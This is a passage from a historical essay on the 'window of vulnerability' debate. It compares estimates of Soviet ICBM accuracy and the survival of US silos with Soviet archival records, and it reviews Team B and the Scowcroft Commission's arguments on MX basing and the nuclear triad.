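| 600 feet (about 180 m) | over 90 percent | 75 to 95 percent |

The simple formula gives 42, 57 and 91 percent for the same three cases, so the elaborate model did not produce a different best estimate, but it did add a range of possible outcomes. A Soviet planner with missiles accurate to 1,200 feet would have had to accept a one-in-twenty chance that 60 percent of the American force survived.

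The study expected the missiles the Soviet Union was then deploying to reach an accuracy of 1,500 feet, and perhaps 1,200. It associated 600-foot accuracy with the next generation, which might arrive in the mid-to-late 1980s. In January 1978, Congress's analysts thus thought the threat to the silos was real but would take several more years and new missiles to become overwhelming.

### Errors that the whole attack shares

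The formula also assumes that the warheads' average point of impact is the silo itself. Analysts call any distance between the two the bias.

In an attack with 2,000 warheads, random errors make some fall long and others short, so the overall result stays close to the expected one. Bias can move the overall result away from the expected one, however many warheads are used, because it shifts many of them in the same direction. An error in the map of a missile field shifts every warhead aimed at that field, and errors in the model of the earth's gravity along the route or unexpected winds over the target can have the same effect.

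Bunn and Tsipis calculated that a bias below about 100 metres would hardly matter, because the lethal radius is three times as large. A bias of 0.15 nautical miles, or about 280 metres, would cut the destruction in their basic attack from 72 to 50 percent. They did not estimate the likelihood of so large a bias, saying only that nobody could realistically rule out one well above 100 metres. An attacker would therefore have good reason to worry about bias, but the possibility of a large one is not enough to predict that the attack would fail.

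Peacetime testing could only partly reduce these doubts. A new American ICBM typically had 25 to 30 test flights early in its deployment and five to ten a year after that. The Soviet Union also tested sparingly, because a single missile often cost more than $10 million. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, but many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000, over a polar route with a different gravity field. American tests also differed from wartime conditions, since crews fired the missiles across the Pacific into a lagoon with some of the calmest weather in the world.

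The hardness of the silos was even less certain. No silo had been exposed to a nuclear explosion, and there were few measurements of blast pressures above 200 psi, a tenth of what a Minuteman silo was supposed to withstand. Soviet planners would also have had to guess the strength of the concrete doors on American silos.

The attack would also be a large operation, since the 2,094 warheads in the worked example would need about 210 missiles with ten warheads each, or 350 with six. Each missile would have to launch on schedule, and Bunn and Tsipis point out that several hundred people would have to cooperate promptly in starting a nuclear war. Reliability figures from test ranges are little evidence of whether they would.

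### Missiles that leave before the warheads arrive

The formula counts a destroyed silo as a success for the attacker even if its missile has already been launched. Soviet ICBMs took about half an hour to reach the United States, and an American president who trusted the warning could have launched in that time. Bunn and Tsipis wrote that Washington had renounced this option, but that no Soviet planner could be confident it would stick to that policy during an attack. Von Hippel, however, writes that the Pentagon adopted a launch-under-attack posture on an "interim" basis and still maintains it.

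Fratricide makes this problem worse for the attacker, because waiting for the debris to fall gives the defender time. With 75 percent reliability, the first wave would leave at least a quarter of the silos untouched, and the defender could launch the missiles in them before the second wave arrived. Those missiles could climb through the dust more safely than warheads could descend through it, because they would be moving much more slowly. The attacker could try to keep them in their silos by exploding more warheads overhead at intervals, a tactic called pindown, but this would use up more of its force.

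Bunn and Tsipis worked out what each setback would do to their basic attack, which used two 550-kiloton warheads per silo with a CEP of about 250 metres:

| Change in the attack | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| None, with 75 percent reliability | 72 percent |
| Silos 20 percent harder than expected | 68 percent |
| Reliability 10 percent lower | 67 percent |
| CEP 10 percent larger | 66 percent |
| Effective yield 25 percent lower | 66 percent |
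| Light fratricide | 65 percent |
| Light fratricide, with surviving missiles launched between waves | 56 percent |
| Light fratricide and all four technical setbacks together | 45 percent |

No single setback ruins the attack. The low figure at the bottom requires everything to go wrong together, which Bunn and Tsipis themselves called unlikely. It is also open to their own complaint about official estimates, that stacking pessimistic assumptions produces an extreme answer. Their more useful result is that any two of the technical setbacks, together with fratricide, bring the destruction below 55 percent. They concluded that a planner could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the silos, and that anyone making an honest prediction could say only that the figure would be between 50 and 90 percent. They called it "grotesquely misleading" to quote a result to two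 significant figures without that range.

Sending more warheads would not have helped the Soviets much. By one calculation, a third wave would have used 1,000 more Soviet warheads to destroy about 250 American ones, raising the worst result from 45 to 57 percent.

All these calculations used a CEP close to the American intelligence estimate, so critics in 1983 could accept the official view of Soviet accuracy and still find the threat exaggerated. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, surveyed more than 40 models of nuclear exchanges and similarly concluded that most reported estimates of American losses were very exaggerated because they oversimplified the attack and disregarded major uncertainties. He added that the same uncertainties would weaken an American strike on Soviet silos. Anyone who discounts the Soviet threat for these reasons therefore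 has to discount the American threat too, including the MX.

### Whose worst case?

Defence planners could reasonably reply that their job was to make sure enough missiles survived even if Soviet weapons worked well. New missiles took years to build, so planners could not wait for proof and had to plan against the accuracy Soviet weapons might have by the time the new missiles were ready. Overestimating that accuracy would waste money, but if they underestimated it, the country might lose most of its ICBMs. John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin described this difficulty in the subtitle of their 1976 article on strategic vulnerability, "The Balance Between Prudence and Paranoia".

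The answer justifies buying insurance against the worst case, but not expecting that outcome, and still less assuming that a Soviet planner would expect it. Bunn and Tsipis distinguish assumptions that are cautious for the defender from those that are cautious for the attacker. From the same range for 1,200-foot missiles, a cautious American can correctly use the end where only 30 percent of the force survives, and a cautious Russian the end where 60 percent does. Officials usually gave Congress and the public the results of a nearly flawless attack, so the American reading got much more attention in the debate than the Russian one.

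Some precautions against a Soviet attack could also increase the risk. The Reagan administration proposed putting 100 MX missiles, with ten warheads each, into existing Minuteman silos. With so few targets to hit, the Soviet Union could use its single-warhead missiles, which carried much larger warheads. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that if these missiles had the best Soviet guidance systems, 200 Soviet warheads could destroy 770 American ones, even after allowing for fratricide and unfavourable variations. The uncertainty that protected 1,000 scattered Minuteman missiles would have given the MX little protection.

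For a deliberate attack in peacetime, uncertainty probably deters the attacker more than it should worry the defender. The attacker would be choosing to start the war and risking its own society on a plan that nobody had ever rehearsed in full. If the attack did worse than expected, the attacker would face hundreds more ICBMs than it had planned for, as well as the American submarines and bombers, which calculations about silos leave out. Scientific American reported that any strike big enough to matter would also kill a great many civilians, so a cautious attacker could not try a small one first and learn from the result.

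This protection depended on Soviet accuracy remaining mediocre. At a CEP of 600 feet, an attack would destroy 75 percent of the ICBMs even with luck at the bad end of the range. Similarly, when Bunn and Tsipis halved the CEP in their own calculation, the attack destroyed more than 80 percent of the Minuteman force despite fratricide and some bad luck. Accuracy had been doubling about every seven years, and they expected missiles this accurate in the late 1980s or the 1990s. *ICBM vulnerability*, a later review in the *American Journal of Physics*, judged that American silos might still be survivable when it was published but would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s. The technical critics were therefore disputing when the silos would become vulnerable more than whether they would. By their estimates, the danger in the early 1980s was smaller than the Committee had claimed, and it was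 likely to grow in the years when the Committee's window was supposed to be closing.

Uncertainty also deters less in a crisis. The Congressional Budget Office considered a case in which Soviet leaders were so convinced that nuclear war was imminent that they struck first to limit the damage to their own country. Such leaders would be comparing an attack with waiting for American missiles to arrive, rather than with peace, so even a doubtful chance of destroying half of those missiles might seem worth taking.

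## American intelligence estimates compared with Soviet records

Calculations of how many American missile silos would survive a Soviet attack depended above all on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which the Soviet Union kept secret and American intelligence agencies had to infer. Soviet papers available since the Cold War show that the missiles were much less accurate than the agencies believed. The papers are less clear about what Soviet leaders wanted the missiles for.

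### How Washington made its estimates

The agencies set out their joint view in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). The CIA produced these with the State Department, the Defense Department and the armed services, and any of them could record a dissent. One series, published about once a year, covered Soviet strategic forces. Kay Oliver, the CIA's chief historian, wrote in the introduction to Steury's *Intentions and Capabilities* (1996), a collection of 41 estimates, that officials based what they told the public about Soviet military power on this series. Satellites and other technical means gave analysts solid evidence about missiles already in the field, but forecasts were "inherently a taller order".

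Some early forecasts were badly wrong. According to Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a December 1957 estimate projected up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, when the Soviet Union actually had four. In the 1960s, analysts instead underestimated the Soviet buildup. In their 1964 estimate, they saw no reason to think that Moscow wanted to match the American number of ICBMs, and they did not forecast a Soviet lead until 1968.

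Garthoff attributes the overestimates partly to analysts leaning towards the worst plausible case, out of the same caution that defence planners later showed over the silos. The analysts also tended to name a period of greatest danger. In November 1950 they expected Soviet strength, relative to the West, to peak in about 1952. NSC 68, a White House policy paper of the same year, put the greatest danger in 1954, and during the missile-gap scare the predicted period was the early 1960s. Garthoff notes that the worst-case estimates of 1946 to 1952 usually placed the threat eighteen months to two years ahead, and that it stayed that far ahead as the years passed.

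### Team B

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers that thought intelligence estimates understated Soviet progress, proposed that a rival team examine the same data. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the idea off, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it in 1976. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes three outside panels, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. Roland Herbst led the panel on missile accuracy, according to Powerbase's *Team B*, and the other technical panel studied air defence.

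"Team B" usually means the panel on objectives. Richard Pipes led it, and its other members were the professor William Van Cleave, Thomas Wolfe of RAND, and the retired generals Daniel Graham and John Vogt. Its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, who was then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The panel's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the organisers deliberately chose people known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat and that twelve weeks was too short for the work.

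The panel's task was narrower than its later reputation suggests. The CIA's paper *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* says the panel was meant to determine whether the data could reasonably support a more threatening interpretation than the usual one. The panel could answer yes without showing that this interpretation was the most likely one.

Pipes and his colleagues mostly accepted the intelligence on Soviet hardware. They argued that analysts relied too heavily on this intelligence and neglected "soft" evidence such as doctrine, Russian history and leaders' speeches. As a result, the panel said, analysts assumed that Soviet leaders reasoned like Americans, an error it called "mirror-imaging". The panel held the same view of Soviet war-fighting aims that Pipes published the following year, and thought Moscow was seeking as much superiority as it could get.

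The panel also forecast a window, inferring that a shorter-term threat might peak "in 1980 to 1983". Its reasons had little to do with missile accuracy. It argued that Soviet doctrine obliged the Communist Party to secure its gains whenever the overall balance of power was favourable, in case the balance shifted back. It also argued that the military buildup was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy and that the West might eventually respond to it.

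The report's weak point is its treatment of contrary evidence. The panel read aggressive statements to Soviet audiences as instructions, because it reasoned that a dictatorship could not risk misleading its own officials. It assumed that reassuring remarks to Westerners were meant to influence foreign opinion. Under these assumptions, almost nothing a Soviet leader said could count as evidence that Soviet aims were defensive. The panel also explained away the Soviet record of backing down from confrontations with the United States by attributing it to military weakness that it believed was disappearing.

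The warning about mirror-imaging was still sound. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and argues that some of the same habits still distort American views of adversaries.

The Senate committee reviewed the exercise in 1978 and approved of using outside critics. It found that the technical panels had led to constructive exchanges between the two sides. But it thought the choice of members for the objectives panel had "predetermined" the result, and it criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate such prominent opponents.

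The senators' separate comments were sharper. Gary Hart called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a test of the official view needed people who doubted it, just as a similar exercise in 1962 would have needed people who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to say whose estimates were correct. He thought nobody could judge the quality of rival estimates without asking which was closer to the truth. That seems right, but in 1978 the committee had no Soviet records to check the estimates against.

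### From 470 metres to 220

According to Podvig, American agencies initially agreed that the MIRVed missiles the Soviet Union began deploying in 1974 had a CEP no better than about 470 metres. They thought the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might achieve 280 metres. On those figures, the Soviet Union could not seriously threaten the silos until the mid-to-late 1980s.

The outside panel disputed the first figure. The agencies initially resisted, but the estimates issued after 1976 generally used about 400 metres. This change alone did not make the existing missiles a serious threat to the silos.

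A larger change followed in October 1977, when the Soviet Union started flight-testing improved versions of its three MIRVed missiles, which Americans called the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. Podvig thinks the agencies mistook these for the new generation, arriving several years earlier than expected. The agencies estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres. The designers had mainly changed the guidance system and the stage that releases the warheads, leaving the rest of the missile almost the same.

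The forecasts for the American silos then became very bleak. An estimate completed in January 1979 projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of 1,000 American missiles in silos could survive an attack with two warheads per silo. If the two warheads succeed or fail independently, each would need an 87 percent chance of arriving and destroying its silo. Even a perfectly accurate missile would therefore have to be at least 87 percent reliable, and analysts generally thought it hard to exceed 80 percent. The attacker could do better by quickly replacing missiles that failed to launch, but that would make an already complicated operation harder.

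The estimate for 1981 was slightly more moderate. It put the expected destruction at 75 to 80 percent "today", rising to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s, if the Soviet Union executed the attack well.

The Pentagon told the public much the same. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power*, it announced in a booklet on Soviet forces that each of the SS-18's ten warheads had a better than even chance of destroying a Minuteman silo. With the accuracy and explosive power in Soviet records, the simple formula puts that chance at about 35 percent, even if the missile works perfectly.

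### The Kataev papers

Podvig's figures come mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who was a senior adviser to the Communist Party secretary in charge of the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The collection, now at the Hoover Institution, contains copies of official documents and notes that Kataev took at the time. It includes tables of every type of ICBM in service each year, the missiles' accuracy and yield, and the hardness of their silos.

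The first Soviet MIRVed missiles turned out to have a CEP of 650 to 700 metres, so the original American estimate of 470 metres already overstated their accuracy. The Senate committee had praised the technical panels as the useful part of the exercise, but the outside challenge on accuracy made the error worse by lowering the estimate to 400 metres.

Soviet planners used accuracy figures of about 350 to 430 metres for the improved missiles. Only a new SS-18 and the silo-based SS-24, which Podvig dates to 1988, achieved 220 metres. Moscow did not decide to develop them until 1983, after the window was supposed to have opened.

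The table below uses the simple formula to show how much the difference in CEP matters. It assumes two warheads per silo, a hardness of 2,000 psi and a reliability of 0.8, and it ignores fratricide. It uses Soviet yield figures throughout, so only the CEP changes for each missile type.

| Missile and warhead | Source of the CEP | CEP | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed missiles, 400 kilotons | American estimate, 1974 | 470 m | 30 percent |
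| First MIRVed missiles, 400 kilotons | American estimates after 1976 | 400 m | 39 percent |
| First MIRVed missiles, 400 kilotons | Soviet records | 650–700 m | 15–17 percent |
| Improved missiles, 500 kilotons | American estimates | 220–280 m | 67–81 percent |
| Improved missiles, 500 kilotons | Soviet records | 350–430 m | 39–52 percent |
| New SS-18 of 1988, 800 kilotons | Soviet records | 220 m | 88 percent |

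Podvig's own model used assumptions more favorable to the attacker. He assumed that 1,500 psi would destroy a silo, that 85 percent of the missiles would work, and that fratricide would not occur. He also counted the missiles actually in service each year. With the American figures for accuracy and yield, his model's results agreed with those in the NIEs. The gap between the American projections and his own therefore comes from the information about Soviet missiles, not from the method of calculation. He found that in 1991 the Soviet force only barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

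The deployment figures help explain the long delay. By 1990 the Soviet Union had 58 of the new multiple-warhead SS-18s and 56 SS-24s in silos, which together carried 1,140 warheads, about half as many as a two-on-one attack would use.

Podvig concludes that the window "did not exist" and that the Soviet force could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman missiles. The second claim goes further than his data support. Under his assumptions, the simple formula shows an attack using only improved SS-18 warheads destroying about 58 percent of the missiles, and the capability he describes for 1991 is higher. His evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the threat in the early 1980s was far smaller than officials reported and took about ten more years to reach the level they described.

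The accuracy figures warrant caution for three reasons. First, they come largely from one official's collection. Second, Soviet engineers recorded a "maximum error" instead of a CEP, so Podvig had to divide it by 2.3 to convert it. A chart of flight tests of the improved SS-17 can be used to check this conversion, because it plots where individual warheads fell and gives a CEP of about 400 metres. Third, the test flights were shorter than wartime flights would have been. Errors usually grow with distance, so the missiles would probably have been less accurate in a war, but Podvig lacked the details needed to adjust for this.

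American intelligence later corrected its estimate of the SS-19's accuracy without access to Soviet archives, but only after the main political argument about the window was over. According to the historian John Prados, whom Podvig cites, the agencies in 1985 changed their estimate of the missile's CEP from 0.12 to 0.21 nautical miles, or from about 220 to 390 metres. The new figure falls in the middle of the range in the Soviet records, so Kataev's figures are unlikely to be badly wrong, at least for that missile.

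### Soviet silos and warhead plans

Comparisons of what each side would have left after a nuclear exchange also depended on how well Soviet silos could withstand an American attack. American estimates of their hardness went as high as 5,000 psi, and in some cases between 15,000 and 25,000 psi. Podvig took these numbers from a later study that inferred them from a NATO target list, so they reflect official opinion less directly than the figures in the NIEs. The Soviet figures are still far lower, with no silo in the tables above 1,500 psi and about two-fifths able to withstand no more than 150 psi.

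| Silo hardness | Soviet silos, 1979 | Soviet silos, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 psi | 334 | 424 |
| 900 psi | 284 | 284 |
| 450 psi | 200 | 110 |
| 150 psi or less | 580 | 560 |

In 1978 American intelligence agencies estimated that about 650 of the 1,400 Soviet silo-based ICBMs could survive an American first strike, and expected the number to rise slightly during the 1980s. Podvig uses Soviet figures to estimate that about 300 would have been available for retaliation in 1979, and thinks the number probably fell afterwards as the United States deployed more accurate missiles. The agencies overestimated both the damage a Soviet attack would do and the force Moscow would have left if America struck first. They began including these comparisons of remaining forces in their estimates in about 1976 or 1977, after Nitze popularised them, and stopped in 1981.

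Forecasts of warhead numbers were more mixed. The 1974 estimate ranged from about 7,000 to 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, and the estimates from 1975 to 1979 ranged from 6,500 to 9,000. The Soviets actually planned to reach 6,200 to 6,500 by the early 1980s and stay there, so the low forecasts were nearly right. In 1981 and 1982, however, analysts projected about 10,000 by 1988 because they assumed Moscow would not observe the SALT II limits.

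That assumption had some basis. Before SALT II, Soviet designers had considered putting as many as 38 warheads on the improved SS-18 and 18 on the improved SS-19. The treaty prohibited such increases on existing missiles. Podvig accepts that it may have stopped these projects, though he thinks the designers may just have found them impractical.

American analysts did well at estimating what they could photograph or watch in development, but much worse at estimating missile accuracy and silo hardness. The total number of Soviet missiles was never much in doubt. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92* projected that the Soviet Union would deploy mobile solid-fuel ICBMs in the middle or late 1980s. Podvig dates the road-mobile SS-25's entry into service to 1985 and the rail-based SS-24's to two or three years later.

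### What the buildup was for

American analysts could have been right about Soviet intentions even where they were wrong about capability, because Soviet leaders might have wanted to be able to destroy the American silos but failed to build good enough missiles. Analysts often inferred this aim from the scale of the programme. In a 1977 estimate, they noted that the buildup had not slowed after the Soviet Union had secured a deterrent and rough equality with the United States, which seemed to imply a larger ambition.

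Podvig argues that the Soviet programme was mainly meant to preserve the ability to retaliate. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, officials fought what participants called the "small civil war" over whether to keep missiles in weak silos, where they would be useful only in a first strike, or to pay for ones that could survive an attack. Officials chose the second option, and designers built the new missiles so that crews could launch them within about three minutes of a nuclear attack on the silo. The government tested the missiles' electronics against nuclear radiation and spent heavily on mobile missiles, warning radars and protected communications.

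Team B's report cites similar evidence for the opposite conclusion. Pipes's panel argued that the hardening of Soviet command posts and communications "clearly demonstrates" that Moscow wanted to fight a nuclear war. Hardening fits either interpretation, since a country that plans to strike first also needs to survive retaliation.

More informative evidence comes from a warhead that the Soviet Union flight-tested between 1978 and 1980 and then shelved. It used radar to steer itself towards its target and would have been much more accurate than existing warheads. Podvig thinks a government set on destroying silos would not have shelved the weapon it needed most. His argument is somewhat persuasive, but he does not document the reason for the decision, and work on guided warheads resumed in 1984, though none entered service.

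The size of the force also had domestic causes. Podvig found that the leadership approved three different MIRVed missiles largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and to save money by reusing old silos. John Hines and two colleagues heard something similar from former Soviet officials, whom they interviewed in the early 1990s for a Pentagon study finished in 1995. According to the National Security Archive, which published the study, the officials complained that the defence industry delivered more weapons than the armed services had asked for. Some industry leaders had objected to cuts because of the unemployment that would follow. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the study, was not persuaded that industry had set the size of the force.

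The interviewees said Soviet military doctrine had never included an unprovoked first strike. A 1968 Defence Ministry study had found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first, and in 1981 the General Staff concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. One general remembered a 1972 exercise in which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. He recalled that Brezhnev trembled when the time came to press a button, and asked whether it was definitely an exercise.

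Official Soviet doctrine nevertheless continued to allow for victory in a nuclear war, as Pipes had reported. But the military's own studies contradicted the doctrine, and according to the interviewees, nobody in the leadership believed the country could survive such a war.

This testimony needs careful handling because the witnesses spoke many years after the events, when their side had lost, and had reasons to present themselves as cautious and to blame the arms industry. They also contradicted each other. One general said the Soviet Union had halted work on a system that would launch missiles automatically after an attack, while several others said it had deployed one for use in crises. The interviews are not completely independent of Podvig's documents, because Kataev was one of the interviewees. The Soviet records of tests and deployments deserve more weight on the points they cover,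 though they seldom explain why leaders made a decision.

Nearly all the witnesses said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. They wanted more ICBMs than the Americans had because they expected Washington to try to keep its lead, and they still did not feel safe once they had them. Parity did not calm Moscow, although many Americans had expected it to.

Historians of American behaviour have found a similar unease. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, concludes that neither government ever firmly accepted that both countries would remain vulnerable, although the technical basis for a durable balance existed by the early to mid 1960s. Each kept trying to escape this vulnerability through new weapons or strategies. The political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green goes further, arguing that nuclear stalemate is fragile enough that competing for an advantage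 can be rational, according to the summary in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*.

This partly supports Team B, which was right that Soviet leaders did not regard mutual vulnerability as comfortable and permanent. The panel had much weaker grounds for inferring that they expected to win a nuclear war or exploit a temporary lead. A government that fears losing its deterrent may build many of the same weapons as one that hopes to disarm its enemy.

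Hines and his colleagues also found that American officials had underestimated the risk of Soviet preemption, which they had come to think improbable. Soviet doctrine excluded an unprovoked attack, but commanders had kept the option of striking first if they saw NATO preparing to use nuclear weapons. According to the interviews, this remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. In an extreme crisis, American preparations intended as a precaution might have provoked a Soviet attack.

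## The Scowcroft Commission's review of the whole nuclear force

Reagan appointed the Scowcroft Commission in January 1983 because the government had spent most of a decade failing to agree on where to put the MX missile. That problem led the commission to ask how much the vulnerability of American silos mattered to a country that also had submarines and bombers. The commission accepted that Soviet missiles could probably destroy the silos, though nobody in Washington could then check the intelligence estimates against Soviet records.

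### A missile with nowhere to go

Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general and former national security adviser, thought the trouble began with how the Air Force argued for the missile. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Interview with Brent Scowcroft* (1987), he recalled that the Air Force wanted something more modern than Minuteman and decided that Congress would be most impressed by a missile that was harder to destroy. He thought it should simply have said that Minuteman was getting old. Albert Carnesale, a Harvard specialist in nuclear policy, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Interview with Albert Carnesale* (1987) that the Air Force cared much more about the missile's "front end", its accurate warheads, than about whether the silo survived.

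Congress accepted the Air Force's position, and in 1976 a conference committee prohibited any spending on putting the MX in fixed silos, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control Scams and Legislating Arms Control* (1983). The Ford administration proposed a buried trench in which the missile would travel before breaking up through the soil to fire. Engineers then found that the trench would magnify the force of a warhead that hit any part of it.

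The Carter administration chose to base the MX missile in multiple protective shelters, so that the Soviet Union would not know which shelters held missiles. Von Hippel describes a plan for 200 missiles on massive transporters, moving among 5,000 shelters along 8,000 miles of special road in Nevada and Utah. Carnesale put the number of shelters at 4,600, or 23 for each missile. If every Soviet warhead worked perfectly, 200 of them would destroy 200 MX missiles in ordinary silos, along with the 2,000 warheads those missiles carried. With 4,600 shelters, the Soviet Union would need 4,600 warheads to destroy the same 2,000.

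This solved the problem in theory but had serious drawbacks. Carnesale imagined telling the people of Nevada and Utah that they would be getting 4,600 targets for Soviet warheads. By 1983 the Soviet ICBM force already carried over 5,000 warheads, enough to cover every shelter once, and without the SALT II limits the Soviet Union might have added warheads as cheaply as the United States could add shelters. Carnesale also thought that if the Soviet Union had copied the scheme, Americans would have assumed every Soviet shelter held a missile.

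Arms control also spoiled the design, according to William Van Cleave, a Team B member who became Reagan's senior defence adviser in the 1980 campaign. In WGBH's *Window of Vulnerability*, he recalled Soviet negotiators objecting that thousands of vertical shelters counted as thousands of new launchers, which the treaty would prohibit. The administration switched to horizontal garages, which cost more and were much less resistant to attack, and gave them roof ports that would open when a Soviet satellite passed over. Van Cleave liked the original idea but thought Carter's version was too cumbersome and too slow to close the window.

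Reagan cancelled the shelters in October 1981. He also rejected a fallback from a panel led by the physicist Charles Townes, which wanted 100 vertical shelters with room for more if the Soviet threat grew. Scowcroft and R. James Woolsey, who had both served on the panel, called the cancellation a mistake, though Woolsey described Carter's shelter scheme in WGBH's *ICBM Modernization* as "sort of a grade C solution". When the administration proposed using existing silos for the time being, a Senate subcommittee replied in March 1982 that the few extra warheads likely to survive did not justify spending $2.6 billion over five years.

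In November 1982 Reagan announced closely spaced basing, or "dense pack", with 100 missiles in 100 new silos built near one another. The first Soviet warheads to explode were supposed to destroy those following them. This effect, called fratricide, also made a Soviet attack on scattered silos hard to predict. Nobody had tested it, and a cautious defender can't count on it, even though a cautious attacker has to worry about it. The plan also needed silos so hard that one warhead could not destroy two of them, and engineers had not yet shown that they could build these. Carnesale recalled that whenever somebody thought of a new way to attack the system, its analysts needed days to work out an answer.

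Critics called it "dunce pack". On 7 December the House of Representatives voted 245 to 176 against funding MX production, according to Miller's *Leaning on Scowcroft* (1983), and Congress withheld the funds for flight tests until the administration found a more credible way to base the missile.

Earlier that year Carnesale and Charles Glaser had published "ICBM Vulnerability: The Cures Are Worse Than the Disease" in *International Security*. The history of the MX gives that position considerable support. Multiple shelters would have made it harder to count missiles, and defending them adequately would have meant exceeding the limits of the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences. Launching on warning risked starting a war by mistake. Harder silos would help for a while, but Carnesale expected the "accuracy improvers" to outpace the "concrete pourers".

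### The commission and its task

In an executive order of 3 January 1983 (Reagan Library, 1983), Reagan told the commission to review the whole programme for modernising strategic forces, with particular attention to ICBMs and ways of basing them. The commission was due to report by 18 February but took until 6 April. By then it had held 28 full meetings and consulted over 200 technical experts.

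Scowcroft chaired the eleven-member commission, whose other members were Nicholas Brady, William Clements, John Deutch, Alexander Haig, Richard Helms, John Lyons, William Perry, Thomas Reed, Levering Smith and Woolsey. Seven senior counsellors also supported the recommendations: Harold Brown, Lloyd Cutler, Henry Kissinger, Melvin Laird, John McCone, Donald Rumsfeld and James Schlesinger. The two groups included four former secretaries of defence and two former secretaries of state. Brown and Perry had defended the shelters while serving under Carter.

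Scowcroft said that he first saw the job as giving the MX "a decent burial". Carnesale, who testified to the commission, thought every member already favoured the missile and that their task was to find the best argument for as many as Congress would accept. Deutch disagreed, saying in WGBH's *The Nuclear Age Tapes A12112-A12113 John Deutch* that most members wanted to modernise the ICBM force but not all thought it essential to go ahead with the MX immediately. He agreed that the problem was political, because no way of basing the missile could be cheap, safe from the most determined attack, and confined to land the public did not use, all at the same time.

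### Two flight times

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces acknowledged that Soviet missiles might be somewhat less accurate in wartime than in tests, but still thought that part of the Soviet ICBM force could probably destroy almost all 1,047 silos. Podvig's later work on Soviet records suggests that even this estimate was too pessimistic.

The commission reached a narrower conclusion about what to do than most accounts suggest. It judged that the vulnerability of the silos "in the near term, viewed in isolation" was not important enough to justify other immediate steps, such as building closely spaced silos or a missile defence for existing ones.

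The main reason was timing. Soviet ICBMs took about half an hour to reach the United States. Woolsey estimated that missiles from submarines close to the coast could hit bomber bases in perhaps five to eight minutes, but these missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos. To attack both bombers and silos, Soviet planners would have to use weapons with different flight times, and they had two basic choices.

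| Soviet choice | American bombers | American ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Launch everything at the same moment | Many might be caught on the ground | Over a quarter of an hour to launch after bombs explode at the bomber bases |
| Make everything explode at the same moment | Alert bombers take off soon after the Soviet ICBMs are launched | Silos hit with no earlier explosions as confirmation |

If Moscow launched everything together, nuclear weapons would already have exploded on American soil when the president decided whether to retaliate, so he would not have to rely on a radar signal. The commission called a launch at that point a "launch after attack" to distinguish it from launching on warning, and argued that no Soviet planner could be confident that the United States would leave its ICBMs in their silos for those fifteen minutes or more.

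The commission acknowledged in a footnote that this argument does not cover an attack that sends thousands of warheads at the ICBM fields without early explosions at the bomber bases. Such attacks include the second choice in the table and a strike on the silos alone, which is close to what Nitze had described. In either case the United States would lose the missiles in the silos unless the president launched them on warning. The timing problem would therefore make it very hard for the Soviet Union to destroy both the bombers and the ICBMs, but a Soviet attack could still destroy the ICBMs alone.

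For the exceptional case, the commission relied on the other American forces and on the uncertainties facing anyone planning such an attack. The United States had 34 missile submarines carrying about 5,000 warheads, compared with about 2,150 on its ICBMs. Even after the losses Nitze had predicted at sea, the submarines would still carry more warheads than the entire ICBM force had before the attack.

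The commission reasoned from this that each part of the triad should ideally be able to survive by itself, but that a part could still contribute a great deal to deterrence if its survival depended on the others. Planners should therefore consider what an attack would do to the whole force. The commission did not conclude that submarines alone were enough. It expected them to remain very hard to find for a long time, but each large submarine would carry about 200 warheads, and a Soviet breakthrough in hunting them would be very serious if the country had nothing else. It recommended research on smaller submarines for the same reason.

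### How long the timing argument would last

Van Cleave complained that the commission had really adopted launch on warning or, at best, launch under attack. Officials of both parties had refused to rely on either. His complaint is partly unfair, because waiting until bombs have exploded at the bomber bases removes most of the danger of a false alarm. But he was right that Soviet planners had another choice, and that if they took it, the United States could save its ICBMs only by launching on warning. He also noted that Brown had told Congress in 1979 that a coordinated attack was difficult but not impossible.

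A president would also need working communications to launch the missiles in the 15 minutes after the first explosions. Van Cleave expected an attacker to strike the warning and command systems at the same time as the bases. The commission evidently saw this danger, because it ranked command and communications first for new spending, ahead of any missile.

Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out that the argument would hold only until the Soviet Union had submarine missiles accurate enough to destroy silos. It could then strike the silos and the bomber bases together, with about ten minutes' warning. The United States planned to deploy a missile of this kind, the Trident II, in 1989, and Stone expected the Soviet Union to follow within a few years. The MX would not be fully deployed until the later 1980s, so its silos might be safe for only a short time,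 even by the commission's standards.

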